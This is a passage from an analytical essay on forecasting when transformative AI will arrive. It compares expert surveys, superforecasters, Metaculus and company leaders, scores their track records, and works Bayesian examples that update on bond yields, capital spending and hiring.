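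All of these cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose investors guessed at random after each of 20 disasters, and each disaster had four possible culprits. They would pick the right company about five times, and those five cases would be written up while the other fifteen were not. Selection also makes investors look worse in some cases. The profitable railway boom of the 1830s is much less well known than the crash that followed. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites Odlyzko's description of yet another boom in the 1860s, which was a disaster for its investors. Technologies that never spread widely, such as airships, are left out of the history altogether.

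Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, comes closer to a fair sample by following political events from the 1840s to 1914. These events affected London bond prices much less after 1881 than before. For more than thirty years, investors who stayed calm in a crisis were usually right, but the exception, the outbreak of war in 1914, is better remembered. A fair record for AI would also have to include the forecasts that investors were right to ignore, such as the repeated promises of self-driving trucks.

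## Combining the signals with surveys and forecasts

People answering surveys or using forecasting websites state directly when they expect AI to reach a given level, so scoring their answers is easier than working out what a bond price implied. A forecaster can take a starting probability from these answers, then adjust it for any further evidence from asset prices, wages and enrolment.

### Dates and definitions

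The main sources give dates up to 88 years apart, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI, as the institute defines it, exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
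| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AI passes the website's own list of tests | Median of about 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI works at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | One to two years |

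The figures for researchers, Metaculus and Amodei come from Sarma and colleagues. They also quote a March 2025 statement in which Anthropic, Amodei's company, predicted powerful AI for late 2026 or early 2027, so its forecast is now up to a year later.

The expert panel's median of 2050 is easy to misquote because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Given an 80% chance that it does, the overall chance reaches 50% when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Under the same assumption, the experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the overall median at about 2057.

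Metaculus questions need an outcome that somebody can check, and such an outcome is usually narrower and easier to achieve than AGI in the ordinary sense. The median forecast was about 2070 in 2020 and is now about 2033. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, have the same problem with definitions, and they also tie up traders' money. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2040 if AGI exists by then. A trader who thinks this 40% likely, and who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, would pay only 20 cents for it today and only 30 cents for the opposite contract. Any price between 20 and 70 cents therefore gives this trader no reason to trade, unless they hope to sell early or the market pays interest on deposits. Sarma and colleagues add that people with a stake in AI companies could manipulate such a thinly traded price to influence opinion.

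### How the wording moves the answers

The 2023 survey of AI researchers contains the largest known wording effect. The researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Firms would need time to adopt such machines, but 69 years seems too long if the machines are better and cheaper at everything, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart also found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

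Summaries sometimes mix up these definitions too. In one chapter, the RAND review describes the 2023 target as machines able to do most jobs as well as an ordinary worker. That easier definition comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), whose respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching it by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The stricter 2023 wording appears in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which reports on a later survey that reused it.

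A forecast of how many people will say something has happened is also not the probability that it will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" description in 2030. The institute corrected the wording after a reader's criticism, according to a note to its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could give that answer while seeing only a 10% chance of rapid progress. If 95% of the panel would choose "rapid" when it had happened, and 15% would choose it when it hadn't, the expected share is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 23%.

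Even a well-worded survey leaves choices to the analyst. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two. Each researcher gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so the analyst has to choose what curve to fit to each set of answers and how to combine the curves. For example, if five researchers put the chance of some event by 2040 at 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 90%, taking the median gives 20% and taking the mean gives 37%.

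The expert panel's answers differ by about that much. Its medians imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. But the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how AI will rank by 2040 on a scale of historical importance, where electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Experts on average gave 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, or 35% for an impact at least as large as agriculture's. Some experts may expect AI to transform society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI, but part of the gap arises because the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians.

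### The record so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known, four of which concerned AI test scores. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
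| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the experts' forecasts made the four results together about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' did. That overstates the experts' advantage, because all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. If they amount to one observation, the ratio is nearer 3. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a simple rule that extended the existing trend did at least as well as either group.

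In Todd's more recent scoring, superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, and several forecasts missed by a wide margin. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 94% by September.

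In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) did somewhat better. They gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or give substantial help, by 2040, though a quarter of them put it at 30% or less.

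Todd says two mistakes led him to underestimate the pace of AI progress. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he assumed a pace halfway between the old and new ones. He also thought of test scores in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% often takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Company leaders were closest. Todd found that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Their record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), where only one of five settled forecasts came true and three of the four misses were claims by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk about 2025. The two results are compatible, because a prediction that comes true eight months late counts as a miss in the ledger and as slight optimism in Todd's article. The ledger's five forecasts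 are also a poor sample, since they were chosen for being high-profile.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was too fast by a similar margin. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that to 75%. Progress has since been faster than their group expected. According to Lifland and colleagues, even the group's most aggressive model in August gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up in AI research that METR's estimates implied three months later. The November forecasts rest more on that one METR report than on anything else, so an error in it would push them later.

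Nearly all of this record concerns capability and revenue over a year or two. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Nobody has a track record of forecasting whether very capable AI will transform the economy. Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy had almost no correlation with views about catastrophe by 2100. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025, and those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

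AI systems now make forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers questions that resolve soon enough to score. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers still need to learn how well these systems answer other kinds of question, such as conditional ones, which ask what would happen if some other event occurred first. A question about interest rates under an AI boom is conditional in this way.

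### Choosing a starting probability

The surveys and forecasts predict AI capability, whereas long-term interest rates react to expected wealth or extinction. A forecaster who wants to combine them has to choose one event and one date. The example below uses transformative AI by the end of 2036.

The expert panel implies a chance of less than 20% that AI will beat professionals at nearly all office work by then. The AI Futures Project's range for 2028 implies well over half. Suppose a forecaster settles on 60%, closer to the higher figure because forecasters who expected slower progress have been wrong more often about capability. The forecaster also gives a 50% chance that such AI, if it arrives, would transform living standards or cause extinction before the end of 2036. Multiplying the two gives 30%. The 50% is the weaker input, because no source's track record helps to judge it.

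### Updating on interest rates

Here, investors "expect" transformative AI if they see at least an even chance of it by 2036. A thirty-year bond is a better test of this than a ten-year bond, which would barely be affected by transformative AI arriving in 2036. With a baseline of 2%, such an expectation would put the thirty-year real yield above 4%. The yield was 2.75% in March 2026, so by this standard investors do not seem to expect transformative AI.

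The forecaster now needs two probabilities. The first is the chance that investors today expect transformative AI by 2036 if it is coming by then. The second is the chance that they expect it even if it isn't, as investors expected too much of railways in 1845. Suppose the first is 50% and the second is 10%.

If we knew directly that investors did not expect AI to arrive, it would be simple to update a 30% forecast that it will. In 100 imagined worlds, AI arrives in 30, and investors fail to expect it in 15 of those. It doesn't arrive in the other 70, and investors rightly don't expect it in 63 of those. Investors therefore don't expect AI in 78 worlds, and it arrives in 15 of them, so the forecast falls from 30% to 19%.

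Investors' expectations can't be observed directly, and interest rates can look ordinary even when investors expect transformative AI. A forecaster might give the savings argument a two-thirds chance of being right. If it is right, she might think rates would look ordinary only 15% of the time when investors expected AI. If it is wrong, perhaps because workers who fear for their wages buy bonds, she might think rates would look ordinary 90% of the time. The weighted average is 40%. When investors don't expect AI, rates might look ordinary 90% of the time and high the other 10% for unrelated reasons.

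The chance of ordinary rates in each kind of world is then

if AI arrives: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

if it doesn't: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if AI is coming divided by its probability if it isn't, which is 0.65 / 0.85, or 0.76. Multiplying the starting odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, by this ratio gives 0.33, which is a probability of about 25%. Doubt about the model has roughly halved the effect of the evidence.

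High rates would have moved the forecast much further, from 30% to 50%, because their likelihood ratio is 0.35/0.15, or 2.3. Ordinary rates move it less because they are likely whether or not AI is coming.

Interest rates are even weaker evidence about AI capability, and a forecaster interested only in capability can almost ignore them. The example started with a 60% chance of AI that can do nearly all office work, including a 30% chance that such AI would lead to transformation by 2036. If investors and rates behave the same way in every world without transformation, seeing ordinary rates lowers the 60% only to 57%.

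### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. The result to compare with is 25%.

| Input | Value in the example | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 10% | 8% | 50% | 43% |
| Investors expect AI when it is coming | 50% | 20% | 29% | 80% | 20% |
| Investors expect AI when it isn't coming | 10% | 2% | 24% | 30% | 27% |
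| Rates look ordinary although investors expect AI | 40% | 10% | 21% | 80% | 29% |
| Rates look ordinary when investors don't expect AI | 90% | 70% | 26% | 99% | 24% |

The starting probability affects the final estimate far more than the evidence from bonds does. If two people start at 10% and 50% and agree completely about how investors behave, they end at 8% and 43% after accounting for interest rates. Interest rates can't settle a disagreement that large, so a forecaster gains more from working on the starting probability than from refining the model of rates.

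The two inputs about the evidence that matter are whether investors would see AI coming and whether their belief would show in rates, and both are more doubtful than the example assumes. Bond prices gave little warning years ahead in the historical cases, which suggests a chance of foresight nearer 20% than 50%. In some of the models in which workers save more, rates stay ordinary whatever investors expect. If the chance of foresight is 20%, and the chance that rates stay ordinary despite it is 80%, then ordinary rates leave the forecast at 30% and high rates raise it only to 32%. A forecaster who holds those views has little reason to look at bond yields for this purpose.

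### Counting shared evidence once

Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and say that agreement across independent methods strengthens the case. But the methods are less independent than this suggests, because their users all watched the same model releases and many read one another's forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round in which the panel forecast technology company valuations, so panellists have had reason to think about share prices too.

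Suppose a forecaster finds four encouraging signs: a chief executive's prediction, a large data-centre budget, a rise in AI shares and an earlier Metaculus date. Each alone would justify a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 5 and raise a 30% probability to 68%. If all four are reactions to one impressive model, they should count as one sign, which raises the probability to 39%. A rough compromise is to count the strongest sign in full and give each of the others a quarter of its weight, by raising its ratio to the power of 0.25. That gives 47%. The choice of a quarter is a judgement, but any reasonable choice is better than treating four reactions to the same news as independent.

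The same problem affects capital spending. The RAND review lists capital spending among the inputs with predictive value, but the companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest forecasts. A forecaster should therefore group a company's budget with its chief executive's predictions, and count only the information the budget provides beyond those predictions.

Continuing the example, suppose companies would spend as much as they do now in 80% of worlds where transformative AI arrives by 2036, and in 50% of worlds where it doesn't, since ordinary profits or fear of a rival could also explain the spending. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, which would raise the probability from 25% to 34%. But the people whose forecasts produced the starting 30% already knew about the spending. If the 30% already reflects half of the evidence from spending, the forecaster should use the square root of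 1.6, about 1.26, which gives 29%, close to the original 30%.

### Suggested weights

Each weight below is the largest factor by which a signal's current reading should raise or lower the odds of transformative AI within ten years. A weight of 1.3 can move a probability of 30% up to 36% or down to 25%, and a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. The weights are judgements based on the evidence for each signal, and they apply only if the forecaster has already removed the signal's overlap with the starting probability. A large update is one that at least doubles or halves the odds.

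| Signal | Useful horizon | Main confounder | Suggested weight and reason | Reading that should cause a large update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher surveys and expert panels | 5 to 30 years | Question wording | Part of the starting probability; they ask the right question, but have been too slow on capability | The median date for an unchanged question moves by ten years or more between rounds |
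| Superforecasters and Metaculus | 1 to 5 years | Narrow targets on Metaculus | Part of the starting probability; strong on short questions, but superforecasters have underestimated AI most | Both put an even chance on full automation of office work within three years |
| AI company leaders | 6 to 18 months | Commercial interest | Part of the starting probability for the next two years only; close on capability, untested on the economy | Leaders of several rival companies postpone their dates by years |
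| Level of long-term real yields | Up to 30 years | Monetary policy and government deficits | 1.3; many investors have money at stake, but few may look that far ahead | Thirty-year real yields above 4% in several countries, without tighter monetary policy or rising default risk |
| Yield changes around AI news | Days to weeks | Other news in the same weeks | 1; economists disagree about what a fall in yields means | None until a model predicts the direction in advance and new data confirm it |
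| AI company valuations | 3 to 5 years | Required return and competition | 1.1; the same price fits a short boom or slow growth | Profit forecasts for AI companies multiply while shares in firms that sell office work collapse |
| Capital spending | 2 to 5 years | Fear of rivals | 1.25; executives have private information, but much of it is already in their forecasts | Budgets double again, backed by signed contracts from customers outside the AI industry |
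| Pay premia | 5 to 20 years | What employers need now | 1; a premium can't show that workers expect AI to take every job | None, though rising pay with older entrants would show which occupations people expect to go first |
| Junior hiring | 1 to 3 years | Earlier overhiring | 1; it mostly reflects current demand | None, because employers plan over too short a period |
| Enrolment | 4 to 10 years | A weak job market | 1; students know little about AI that the news hasn't told them | Total enrolment falls sharply while graduates still find work easily |
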